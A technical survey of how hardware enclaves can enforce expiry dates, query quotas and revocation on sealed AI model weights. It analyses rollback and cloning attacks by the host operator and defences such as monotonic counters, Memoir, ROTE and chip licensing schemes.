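# Enforcing expiry and revocation of AI model weights inside hardware enclaves

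## What sealed model weights need before they can expire

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Others publish their weights. The deployment advice in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) starts from the fact that no developer can take back an open-weight release. Sealed delivery is a middle course in which the developer gives the recipient an encrypted copy that decrypts only inside an enclave on the recipient's machine. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates and encrypts to protect it from everything else on the computer and from the computer's operator.

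The enclave runs code that the developer has approved, and that code can in principle enforce limits on a sealed copy of the model. Expiry is a limit fixed in advance, either a date or an amount of use, after which the enclave will not run the model. Revocation is the developer's decision, after delivery, that the model must stop running. Encryption alone provides neither. Enclaves protect secrets well, but they have no memory that survives a restart and no reliable clock of their own, and these two gaps cause most of the difficulty.

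Companies already sell systems for delivering protected weights to customers. In a reference architecture for running closed models on customers' premises, NVIDIA proposes that the model provider keep exclusive control of the weights while the customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the firms that protect proprietary weights this way, and Wheatley reported in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) that two more large suppliers are moving onto customers' sites. The tools for attaching conditions to a model are newer. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open format called the Weight Custody Manifest in 2026, but Pogorelec reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence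 instead of evidence from real chips.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that locking models to hardware could at best help safety in niche applications, because the special hardware is a barrier to ordinary users and smaller developers. That judgement concerns staged release to the general public, where it seems right. A single institution that buys a licence for a single server is the kind of niche where the approach might work.

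### How a sealed model reaches the recipient

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describe much the same sequence.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and ships them. Red Hat packs them into an encrypted container image, the usual package for cloud software, which is useless to anyone who copies it on the way.
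2. The recipient starts the enclave program. It holds a loader and no secrets, since anyone could dig a secret out of the program file. The hardware computes a hash of the code, known as its measurement.
3. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that shows which software the enclave is running and on what kind of chip. The statement includes the temporary public key.
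4. A key broker, the server that guards the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If both are right, it encrypts the model key under the temporary public key and sends it back. The recipient's computer carries these messages without being able to read the key.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them in a protected region of its own.
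6. The enclave encrypts whatever it will need after a restart and writes it to disk. This is sealing.

The broker's check prevents the recipient from getting around the expiry rule by deleting it. Removing the date check from the enclave program changes the program's measurement, and the broker then withholds the key. The rule still has to be correct to begin with, since attestation proves which code is running but not whether that code is good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes this point, and treats a measurement as evidence of good code only if it can be traced to audited source that others can rebuild.

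The GPU needs the same protection. Some systems attach an unprotected accelerator to a CPU enclave, so the weights cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that arrangement "not airtight". Their paper also leaves out the links between GPUs, which matter because a frontier model spans many GPUs. VentureBeat described NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, as the first rack-scale system to extend the protection across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

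Sealing works differently on different chips. On Intel SGX, which protects a single program, the chip derives the sealing key from its own secret and the enclave's identity, so the same program on another machine derives a different key and cannot open the file. Briongos, Karame and colleagues explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that the developer chooses whether that identity is the exact program or the developer's signature. If the seal is tied to the exact program, an updated version cannot open the old data. If it is tied to the signature, updated versions can open the data, but so can any older release from the same developer, including one with a known hole in its expiry check.

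Most clouds now favour confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual machine instead of one program. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for them in which an outside party checks the attestation and encrypts the storage keys to a temporary key inside the machine. The temporary key is lost when the machine's memory is cleared, so the machine must request the storage keys again after a restart. An SGX enclave that has sealed the model key to its own disk can recover it after a restart without contacting anyone.

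### What stays in the host's hands

Everything on the recipient's computer outside the enclave is the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control all of it, together with the network around it. The attacker in Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues' *ROTE* (2017), an early system against the tampering described below, also decides when enclaves run and when the machine reboots. Leaving aside attacks on the chip itself, the recipient's powers come to this:

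- Disk. The host stores the sealed files and can hand back any version it has kept.
- Clock. An enclave that asks the operating system for the time gets whatever time the operator has set.
- Network. The host cannot read or forge a properly encrypted and signed message, but it can delay one, drop it, or deliver an old one again.
- Power. The host can stop the enclave at any moment, including halfway through an update of its records.
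- Copies. Only memory and processor capacity limit how many instances of an enclave the host starts. Briongos and colleagues report Intel's own acknowledgement that SGX has no mechanism to tell two instances of one program on one machine apart.

The power switch does not harm the developer. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann et al., 2026), which describes a system for training models on private data inside an enclave, notes that an enclave generally cannot guarantee availability when an adversary can stop it at will, but a model that expires is supposed to stop anyway. The other four items on the list can all keep the model running longer than agreed.

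### Why an old record passes for a new one

Suppose a hospital licenses a sealed model for its own server, with a limit of 30 days and 100,000 queries. The enclave keeps a licence record of the number of queries used and seals it to disk at every query, or about every 26 seconds if queries are evenly spaced. At the end of day 1 the record shows 3,000 queries used, and the operator copies the file. On day 29 it shows 95,000 used, leaving 5,000. The operator then stops the enclave, restores the day-1 file and restarts the enclave. The record again shows 97,000 queries left, so the server can answer 192,000 in all, and the operator can use the same copy to reset the count again.

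This is a rollback attack, and the enclave's own checks don't detect it. The chip and program are the same as on day 1, so the enclave derives the same sealing key and decrypts the file. The authentication tag, which would reveal any alteration, is valid because the enclave wrote the file itself. Sommer and colleagues make the same point about any stale snapshot. The file's contents are valid too. The enclave had the true count in memory, but the restart erased it because the processor "does not hold persistent state across enclave executions", as Matetic and colleagues write.

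Cleverer code would not help, because it could not distinguish an honest restart from a dishonest one. In the honest case, the power fails at the end of day 1 and the hospital restarts its server with the latest record, which shows 3,000. In the dishonest case, the operator restores that same record on day 29. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel et al., 2024) describes an enclave's next state as a function of its previous state and its input, *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁). The program *f* and the restored state *s*₀ are the same in both cases, and the host can supply the same input *i*₁, so the result must be the same too. A licence that survives power cuts has to allow the honest restart, so it also allows the dishonest one.

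According to *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), a running enclave can detect a swapped disk by comparing it with a checksum in its memory, but once the host has crashed the enclave, the attack looks exactly like an ordinary failure. The problem is older than sealed AI models. *Self-Expiring Data Capsule using Trusted Execution Environment* (2019), a design for data that becomes unreadable after a set time, lists properly sealed but stale data among the threats to SGX.

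Stronger encryption does not help, because the operator does not forge anything. The enclave needs an input that differs between the honest and dishonest histories and that the host cannot choose. A trustworthy clock is not enough, because it would read day 29 both in the dishonest case and if the hospital had lost power on day 1 and left the server off for four weeks. The number of times the record has changed does differ, so that number must be stored where the host cannot alter it. This could be a monotonic counter (a stored number that only goes up) in the recipient's own hardware, a group of other enclaves, or the developer's server.

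The operator has a quicker method that doesn't need old files. In a cloning attack, he starts ten copies of the enclave from the same fresh record on day 1, and each begins using its own 100,000 queries. The sealed file opens only on the chip that made it, so the copies stay on one server unless the broker gives the key to another, but a large server can run several copies. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 open to cloning, including three whose monotonic counters made them safe against rollback. A counter that an enclave checks only at startup doesn't prevent cloning, because every copy can read the same correct value and continue. Keyfort, a research design in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), therefore handles cloning separately from rollback and from its check that a program is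 the latest version.

### What each kind of limit requires

A fixed end date is the easiest limit to protect because it never changes, so the developer can write it into the enclave program or a signed licence. Wilde and colleagues point out that an enclave whose stored data never change cannot be rolled back, because there is no earlier version to return to. Cloning doesn't help either, since all the copies stop on the same day. The hospital's operator therefore gains nothing from the day-1 file. He would need to change the clock, so the limit is only as secure as the enclave's defence against clock changes.

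A query quota needs no clock, but it does need a record that withstands both rollback and cloning, and the enclave has to update that record before it answers. Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that blocks a user after ten wrong passwords. If the program does not force the count onto the disk before it answers, an attacker can crash it in between and guess again, without any rollback. The same attack works on the hospital's quota. Because a language model sends out its answer piece by piece, the enclave has to update the protected record before it releases the first word. If each update is slow, the enclave can mark a hundred queries as spent in advance. The hospital then loses at most a hundred queries it paid for in a crash, whereas saving the count after every hundred answers could let that many go uncounted at each crash.

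A developer might instead sell 30 days of running time, measured by a timer that starts at zero whenever the machine boots. The enclave would have to add up the time from each session and seal the total. If the host then restored the sealed file from day 1, the enclave would read one day used and 29 left. This limit therefore needs both a record the host can't roll back and a timer it can't slow down.

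A revocation message from the developer is not enough to stop an enclave from serving a model. The host can drop the message, and the enclave cannot distinguish a dropped message from one the developer never sent. Even if the message arrives and the enclave writes "revoked" in its sealed record, the operator can restore an earlier record. The enclave therefore needs regular confirmation that it may continue, and it must fail closed, which means it stops serving the model whenever it cannot get that confirmation. The confirmation must also be fresh, or the host can replay an old one. A common remedy is for the enclave to send a new random number each time and accept only a signed reply that contains it. A lease, which is a permission for a short fixed term, then limits how long each reply stays valid.

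Pattern Labs and Anthropic say operators must remove a retired enclave's access to the key service, especially after someone finds a flaw in it, because attackers could otherwise run the old enclave and use its access. This blocks later requests for the key, but it does not stop an enclave that is already running or one that has sealed the key on its own disk. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an account of the Weight Custody Manifest, accordingly treats keeping an authorization current separately from the first release of the key. An earlier proposal, *OML* (2024), goes further by requiring the user of an encrypted model in an enclave to obtain a permission string for each input. The outside party that issues the strings can then count and refuse queries, but the model cannot be used when the connection to that party is down.

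| Limit | Trusted clock | Record safe against rollback and cloning | Fresh word from the developer | What the operator does if the protection is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Sets the clock back |
| Quota of queries | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Restores the day-1 record or starts several copies |
| Running time since boot | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Slows the timer or restores the record |
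| Revocation | Needed to limit the age of the last confirmation | Not needed if every restart requires a new confirmation | Needed | Blocks the message or replays an old one |

The hospital's licence combines a date with a quota, so if one fails, the other still restricts use. If only the date works, the hospital can run at most as many queries as its server can process in 30 days, and if only the quota works, it can run 100,000 queries over any length of time. A developer worried about heavy misuse would care more about the quota, and one worried about an outdated model staying in service would care more about the date.

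### Stopping the model and getting it back

Chu and colleagues define a rollback attack as one that changes what a program reads from disk so that it reflects only a prefix of the earlier operations. The day-1 file fits this definition because it contains the first 3,000 queries but not the next 92,000. Chu and colleagues also define two levels of defence. An application has rollback detection if it always detects such an attack. It may lose its data and be unable to continue, but it never runs on stale data. They write that detection turns rollback attacks into denial-of-service attacks. An application has rollback resistance if, after an attack, it always recovers to a state it could have recovered to without the attack.

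That trade-off suits the developer. Chu and colleagues consider a company whose database runs in someone else's cloud, where the cloud operator is the attacker and the company wants its data back. At the hospital, by contrast, the party that can roll back the record is also the one that loses the service. If an operator tries the day-1 file on day 29, the model will not start, and the developer loses nothing.

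The check that catches a cheat restoring an old copy can also stop a hospital's model after an accident. If a disk fails and a technician restores last night's backup, the count in the backup won't match the protected count. Inside the enclave, this backup is indistinguishable from a cheat's old copy, so the model stops in the middle of the working day. A power cut can have the same effect without any backup, if it comes after the protected count has advanced but before the new record reaches the disk. Kirschte and colleagues make recovery from such crashes a separate requirement, and their system allows only the interrupted computation to run again.

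Full resistance to rollback requires an up-to-date copy of the data somewhere else. ROLLBACCINE sends each disk write to a second machine, with an overhead of no more than 19 percent in all but one of its benchmarks. In a test on a 600-gigabyte disk, a damaged machine took about 11 seconds to fetch its checksums from the second machine and about 395 seconds to verify the disk, on top of the time to start up. Sommer and colleagues class model weights as write-once data, so unless the developer replaces a faulty model, the hospital only needs a current copy of the licence record, which is a few dozen bytes.

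Who holds the second copy matters more than its size. If it is in the hospital's server room, the operator can shut down both machines together and restart them with old data. If the developer holds it, recovery may depend on whether someone there believes the account they are given over the phone of what happened to the disk.

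## Keeping the licence record in the recipient's own hardware

The hospital's server can hold the protected count itself, provided the machine contains a little memory that the operator cannot rewrite. Once the developer has delivered the key, the enclave needs no network, so the model can run in a building with no outside connection. The developer does not learn how often or when the doctors use it. If the developer goes bankrupt in the second week, the hospital still gets the rest of the 30 days it paid for. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, want to move most AI use onto local machines, and they list as a benefit that a vendor's outage would then not affect the customer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar promise for rules built into AI chips. Their chip would never be "phoning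 home" without its owner's permission, and it should work in an air-gapped room (one with no network link).

A licence record kept only in the recipient's hardware gives the developer no way to revoke the licence. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw on day 12 can't reach a machine that never connects to an outside server, and has to wait for the licence to run out. The local design can therefore enforce only expiry, and it suits usage quotas better than end dates, because an end date also needs a trustworthy clock.

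### The counter and the sealed file

The basic protocol ties each sealed record to a monotonic counter. Suppose the enclave reserves queries in batches of 100, so the hospital's quota of 100,000 queries is 1,000 batches.

1. At delivery the enclave sets up a counter that no other program can raise or delete. It seals a record that contains the number of queries used, which is zero, and the counter's value, *c* = 0.
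2. Before it answers the first query of a batch, it raises the counter to *c* + 1.
3. It seals a new record with the new total and the value *c* + 1, and the host writes the file to disk.
4. After a restart it opens whatever file the host supplies, reads the counter, and runs the model only if the two values match.

By the end of day 1, the hospital has used 3,000 queries and the counter stands at 30. By day 29, it has used 95,000 queries and the counter stands at 950. If the operator then restores the day-1 file, the enclave reads 30 in the file and 950 in the counter, and does not start.

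The weak point is the gap between steps 2 and 3. If the power fails on day 29 just after the enclave has raised the counter to 951, the newest file on the disk still carries 950, and nobody can produce a file that carries 951. Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011) point out in *Memoir*, a Microsoft Research design for protecting a program's stored state, that the counter will then always be ahead of every file the host can offer, so the program never runs again. The hospital loses its last 5,000 queries. If the power had failed on the evening of day 1, it would have lost 97,000.

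On the desktop PC that Parno and colleagues used, forcing a small file onto the disk took 43 milliseconds. At that speed, 1,000 batches leave the gap open for 43 seconds in total, so a power cut at a random moment in the 30 days has about one chance in 60,000 of falling within it. If the enclave updated its record at every query instead, the gap would be open for about 72 minutes in total and the chance would be about one in 600. A single hospital could accept either risk, but a developer with thousands of customers would get calls from locked-out hospitals and have to decide which to believe.

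Letting the enclave accept a file that is one step behind the counter is a poor fix because it lets the operator double the quota. Suppose the operator uses batch 951 and then restarts with file 950, which records 95,000 queries. The enclave accepts the file, raises the counter to 952 and seals a total of 95,100. File 951 already recorded that total, so batch 952 is not counted. By doing this at every second batch, restarting each time with the file before last, the operator gets two batches for each one recorded.

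The enclave can also reverse the order, sealing the file labelled 951 before it raises the counter, and answering only after both steps. If the power fails after the file is sealed but before the counter is raised, the counter still reads 950. The hospital can then restart with file 950 and lose nothing, provided it has not yet deleted that file.

Writing the file before the counter moves prevents the lockout, but it lets the operator collect two different files with the same label. Suppose the enclave lets users reserve any number of queries at a time. With the counter at 950, the operator reserves one query, waits until the file labelled 951 is on the disk, and cuts the power before the counter moves. That file shows 95,001 queries used. The operator keeps a copy, restarts with file 950, reserves 100 queries, lets the counter rise to 951, and uses all 100. He then restarts with the earlier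 file 951. Its label matches the counter, so the enclave accepts it, and 99 queries go unrecorded.

When every batch is the same size, the host gains nothing from this attack, because any file labelled 951 shows 95,100 queries. The total in the file is always 100 times the counter, so the enclave can ignore the file, read the counter and stop at 1,000. In a power cut, the hospital loses at most the 100 queries of the current batch. Copies of the enclave running side by side can't exceed the quota either, as long as each copy has to raise the same counter for every batch it serves. For a plain quota this seems the strongest form of local enforcement, and it is also the simplest. It needs a counter that belongs to this licence alone and that the host cannot delete and recreate at zero.

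### Records that hold more than a count

Many licences would require recording more than a single number. The hospital might divide its quota among wards, pay by the length of each answer, or buy hours of running time. In those cases the contents of the record depend on what the users did, and both crash problems come back.

Memoir solves them by storing a summary of the whole history in place of a number. Write *r*ₙ for the *n*th request. The summary starts at *H*₀ = 0, and each request updates it:

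*H*ₙ = Hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

The sign ‖ means the two items are joined end to end, and a secure hash makes it infeasible to find another sequence of requests with the same result. The current summary is stored in the protected memory of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most PCs, and the host stores everything else. The TPM can restrict access to that memory so that only the program that owns it can use it.

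The host first writes each request to disk beside the latest sealed snapshot of the program's state. The program checks that the snapshot contains the summary now in the TPM. It then writes the new summary to the TPM, carries out the request, and returns the answer with a new snapshot.

If the power fails after the TPM holds *H*ₙ but before the new snapshot reaches the disk, the host still has the previous snapshot and the request *r*ₙ. The host supplies both to the program, which computes Hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ) and compares the result with the value in the TPM. If they match, the program carries out the request again. For example, if the power failed during a hospital's 95,001st query, the hospital can resubmit that query and get its answer, with the total at 95,001. If the operator submits a different query instead, the hash doesn't match and the program rejects it.

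Parno and colleagues rejected letting the program compute first and commit afterwards, because the host would see the size of the encrypted answer and the time it took before deciding whether to let the request count. In their example, an attacker uses this to guess passwords without limit. With a language model, the length of an encrypted reply could be enough to tell a bare "no" from a page of instructions.

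Replay is harmless only if the program does the same thing the second time. Memoir requires programs to be deterministic and does not support multithreaded ones. It supplies randomness from a generator whose seed is part of the sealed state. A large language model samples its words at random and runs across thousands of GPU threads, which may not add numbers in the same order each time, so a replayed question could get a slightly different answer. The leak is small, because each power cut gives one extra answer to one old question.

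A shortcut that puts only the licence record in a small deterministic program, which hands out batches of queries to the model, could cause a worse leak. Replaying "reserve batch 951" would return permission for another 100 queries, which the operator could use for new questions. After a crash, the licence program should recover its total but treat the interrupted batch as used.

Memoir's summary takes up 20 bytes of a TPM's protected memory, but Parno and colleagues expected that memory to survive only about 100,000 writes. At one write per query, the hospital's licence would use up all of them in a month. Writing once per batch of 100 queries would cut that to 1,000 writes a month. Rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request, which is small compared with the time a large model takes to write an answer. The TPM's monotonic counters were slower, since two of the three chips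 tested allowed an increment only about every four seconds.

A faster version, Memoir-Opt, keeps the running summary in a TPM register that does not wear out. Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and a reboot clears it. Before the machine shuts down, a checkpoint routine has to fold the register into the lasting memory. An operator could try to skip the checkpoint by cutting the power, so Memoir-Opt sets a guard bit in the lasting memory whenever the register is in use. If the program finds the register cleared and the guard bit still set, it knows the checkpoint was skipped and stops trusting its record. The operator could also try to rebuild an old register value by replaying old requests, so each update mixes in a secret that only the program holds.

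This version writes to non-volatile memory only twice per boot, and Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would last over 136 years. However, it needs an uninterruptible power supply, because a power failure without warning looks the same as the attack and locks the record permanently. They also did not build the firmware hook that would run the checkpoint in a crash. For the hospital, batching achieves most of the saving without a backup battery.

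Parno and colleagues proved the safety of both versions in 5,816 computer-checked steps. The proofs cover an operator who controls the disk, the software and the power, but not one who reads memory or processor registers with laboratory equipment.

Strackx and Piessens (2016), in *Ariadne*, state the same problem as three requirements:

- An attacker must not be able to pass off an old state as the current one.
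- Once the program has accepted an input, it must continue with that input or never advance.
- A loss of power must never leave the program unable to resume.

The counter-and-seal protocol fails the third requirement in its first order and the second in the reverse order, which is why the operator could swap a 100-query reservation for a one-query reservation. Ariadne meets all three requirements and changes only one bit of non-volatile memory per update. One bit is the minimum, because the enclave can reject an old file only if some protected state has changed since that file was saved. Ordinary binary counting often changes several bits at once (four when 0111 becomes 1000), but a Gray code orders the numbers so that each differs from the next in one bit.

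The saving matters for cheap devices whose memory wears out. Ariadne needs only some non-volatile memory that the attacker cannot write to. In 2016, Strackx and Piessens presented it as ready for use on Intel's SGX processors, for which Intel supplied a counter service at the time.

Programmers make mistakes in these protocols. Jangid, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, checked enclave programs with formal methods and found flaws, some of which the programs' developers have since addressed. A developer who sells sealed models would do well to use the fixed-batch counter wherever it fits, because it leaves little room for error.

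### Licences for models

Researchers have proposed selling models this way since at least 2018, when Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues designed *MLCapsule*, a system that runs a model inside an SGX enclave on the customer's own computer. The customer's data never leaves the machine, and the provider can keep the weights secret and charge per query. They built it for two image-recognition networks, when an SGX enclave had about 90 megabytes of protected memory. They aimed to ensure that a customer would learn no more from the local copy than from querying a server.

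Hanzlik and colleagues' formal model of the hardware gives each enclave an internal state that carries over from one run to the next. Real SGX enclaves do not keep that state, which allows rollback, and the paper points to hardware counters and distributed software as remedies. Charging per query therefore depends on a component that others have to supply. The design needs no clock because the provider sells queries rather than time. Little money is at stake in their example. At the price they cite for Google's image service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the hospital's whole quota would be worth $150. An operator has a much stronger incentive to cheat with a frontier model.

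Seven years later Vinjam and Narukulla propose "hardware-bound licensing" for models on office servers and personal computers. The vendor's licensing server acts as the key broker and sends each attested device a token that contains the decryption key and that only that device can open. They believe the idea is new, although MLCapsule had already sealed weights to an enclave on the customer's machine.

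Their licensing mechanism restricts where a model runs but not for how long. It specifies no expiry date, counter or clock, so a hospital that held such a token could keep using it for as long as the hardware lasted. A TPM, one of the types of hardware they accept, has monotonic counters, so a developer could use it to add a quota. They also accept Arm's TrustZone and Apple's Secure Enclave, but a developer would have to establish what counter, if any, the licence could use on those.

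### Licences for chips

The most detailed plan for an offline licence limits the chip instead of the model. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed that exported AI chips should stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licences. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

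When the chip starts, it checks for a licence with a valid signature, the chip's identity and a higher number than any licence it has used before. It records that number in protected memory and adds the amount of work the licence allows to a meter, which counts down as the chip does that work. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. This process does not require the chip to have the date.

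As with the hospital's batches, the design counts an allowance as used before the work begins, so whatever is left on the meter is lost when the power goes off. Petrie accepts that loss because keeping the remainder would require rewritable memory that outsiders cannot write to, and he doubts that every chip has it. If the licence numbers were stored in ordinary flash memory, even signed, the owner could restore an old copy and use a licence again.

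Petrie suggests storing the licence records in spare eFuses, bits inside the chip that it can burn once and never restore. Since each update must change at least one bit, a chip with *n* spare fuses can record at most *n* licences. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, the hospital's quota would come in blocks of 1,000 queries, and the hospital could lose up to 1 percent of the total in a power cut. With ten fuses, it could lose up to 10 percent. Petrie read NVIDIA's documentation as implying that its H100 chip has the necessary protected memory, but could not tell how much is free.

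Licences like these also make slow revocation possible again, because a regulator can stop issuing them and the chip then runs only until its last licence is spent. An owner who expects this can hoard licences, so Petrie proposes making the chip prove that it has used the old ones before it gets more. For a sealed model, the same rule would mean that withdrawing permission takes effect, at the latest, when the queries already delivered run out. A developer who delivers 100,000 queries at once can't revoke any of them, while one who delivers 5,000 at a time has to hear from the hospital about every day and a half.

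Later papers keep Petrie's idea but vary the unit that the licence limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords that unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or slows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) measures the budget in arithmetic operations and lets people carry renewal requests by hand, so that a chip without a network connection can still get its licence. It names forged licences as a key risk. In the hospital's case, a thief who stole the developer's signing key could forge licences for new quotas, and the counter would accept them because none had been used before. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several key holders.

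The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is more ambitious. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that inspects everything going in and out. The processor could, for example, require an unexpired licence for computations of a certain size. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor block the chip unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months.

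To enforce a deadline like that, the processor must measure three months, and it can't do so by counting finished work, because an idle chip does none. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists accurate timekeeping among its design goals, along with secure storage and resistance to physical attack. FlexHEG thus assumes a better clock and better secure storage than MLCapsule or Petrie's firmware licence do. It was also further from existing hardware. The 2024 team was assembling a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all its security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that hardware built into the chips would take about four to eight years to displace older accelerators in frontier development.

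*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a flexHEG chip that can fall back to a baseline set of simple, restrictive rules when its licence expires, instead of shutting down. This approach would carry over well to models, since a developer could ship a smaller model without a quota alongside the licensed one. If the counter ran out, or a crash locked the record, the hospital's staff would still have an assistant, though a worse one, until someone resolved the problem.

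### Adding a counter to the firmware

All of these schemes depend on a counter that the host cannot reset, and some processors let engineers add one. Keyfort, the toolkit in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, does this for RISC-V, an open processor design. On these chips, a small piece of trusted firmware called the security monitor starts each enclave and isolates it from the operating system. Keyfort adds functions to the monitor that let an enclave create, read, increment and release a counter. As in the basic protocol, the enclave seals the counter's value into its record and, after a restart, compares the sealed value with the counter.

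Keyfort ties the counter to a software identity that stays the same across versions, and the monitor will not start any version older than the latest one installed. The developer can therefore fix a fault in the expiry check without resetting the hospital's count, and the operator cannot go back to the faulty release. In Memoir, the old program instead verifies the new program, encrypts its own state for it, and then permanently stops accepting requests.

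Keyfort's state-continuity code, which also protects against cloning and old software versions, is about 160 lines long, and each counter takes up 24 bytes in the monitor. On a four-core development board, using the counter added 0.88 to 1.63 percent to the time needed to seal or open a 16-byte record, and less than 0.01 percent for a one-megabyte record. A licence record is closer in size to the 16-byte record, but at one update per batch the delay would not be noticeable. Keyfort also measures how long an enclave has been running, which would suit a licence sold by the hour.

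A counter in the monitor's working memory survives a restart of the enclave but not a restart of the machine. To keep the counter through a reboot, the monitor needs storage that resists rollback, and Keyfort proposes the replay-protected block in the flash storage common in vehicles. Without such a block, an operator could reboot the server and roll back the monitor, including its counters. A software counter therefore still depends on some memory that the host cannot rewrite.

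Keyfort was designed with cars in mind, where a manufacturer might want to stop a driver from bypassing a subscription. Its test board has 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a frontier model. The monitor could be modified because Keyfort builds on Keystone, an open-source RISC-V monitor. A developer who ships a model to an Intel or AMD server cannot edit the equivalent layer and has to use whatever counter the manufacturer provides.

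## Keeping the licence record with a group of other enclaves

A server without a usable counter can store its count on other machines. Matetic and colleagues designed ROTE this way because they argue that a single platform cannot prevent rollback efficiently, but several can help each other do it. An enclave loses its working memory when it restarts, but machines rarely all restart at once, so a number held in memory by several enclaves survives the loss of any one of them. The hospital's operator can restore any file on his own disk, but he can't change the memory of an enclave on someone else's server. Ordinary memory also doesn't wear out, whereas Intel's counters failed after about a million writes when Matetic and colleagues tested them.

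### How ROTE stores a count

Each machine in a ROTE group runs a small service program called the rollback enclave, which keeps the counters for the applications on its own machine and holds copies of the other machines' counters. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to choose the group's machines at the start.

Suppose the hospital's server belongs to such a group and its model enclave wants to start batch 951 of the licence. Matetic and colleagues describe an update in two rounds:

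1. The model enclave asks the rollback enclave on the same machine to raise its counter from 950 to 951.
2. The rollback enclave raises the counter, signs the new value and sends it to the rest of the group.
3. Each of the other machines stores the value in memory and sends back an echo.
4. When enough echoes have arrived, the rollback enclave returns each one to its sender. The sender checks that it matches and replies with a final acknowledgement.
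5. When enough acknowledgements have arrived, the model enclave seals its record with the value 951 and answers the queries.

A restart erases the rollback enclave's memory. The enclave then sets up new session keys with the others, requests the latest values they hold, and compares the highest with the value in its own sealed file. It gives the model enclave a count only after this comparison, and the model enclave checks that count against the licence record as it would a local counter.

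The word "enough" in steps 4 and 5 hides some arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of machines that store the counter and *q* the number of replies the enclave waits for. Up to *u* machines may be silent, because they are down or because the host blocks their messages, and up to *f* may lie, because an attacker has broken their chips. The enclave can't wait for more replies than it is sure to get, so *q* = *n* − *u*. The update to 951 reached *q* machines and the question after the restart also reaches *q* machines, so at least 2*q* − *n* machines took part in both. At least one of those must be honest, which means 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1. Putting the two conditions together gives ROTE's group size:

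*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

With one machine giving false answers and one not responding, the group needs four machines and a quorum of three. Any two quorums then share at least two machines, and only one of those can be giving false answers.

A broken machine can also stay silent, as Decentralized Thoughts (2023) points out in an analysis of the formula. The group therefore keeps working with *f* broken machines only if *u* is at least *f*, so it needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines. If *u* is smaller, the count is still safe but the broken machines can halt the service, which the developer of a sealed model would accept but the hospital would not.

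For sealed weights, though, *f* can probably be zero. An attacker who can break enclaves open would start with the one that holds the weights, and would no longer need to cheat the counter. Three machines with a quorum of two would then be enough. The exception is when the helpers run on older or weaker chips than the server with the model, since an attacker might be able to break the helpers but not the server.

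Matetic and colleagues showed that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting every participating platform to its initial state. Most of the argument about sealed models concerns this exception, because a licence starts with a full quota, which such a reset would restore.

### What other designs changed

ROTE raises the counter before the application seals its record, so a power cut between the two steps can lock the hospital out, as it can with a local counter used in that order. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by having the group store a hash of the program's state and its next request instead of a counter value. The enclave writes the request to disk, then records the hash with the group before carrying out the request. As in Memoir, the enclave can finish an interrupted request after a crash, but the program has to be deterministic.

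Narrator needs 2*f* + 1 machines, where *f* now counts those that have crashed or have not finished restarting. Niu and colleagues assume that nobody breaks the chips. They also found a flaw in ROTE's restart procedure that lets an attacker run two groups in parallel, which would give the hospital two quotas. In Narrator, a machine accepts new session keys from a restarted machine only after at least *f* others have confirmed that the restarted machine still belongs to the group.

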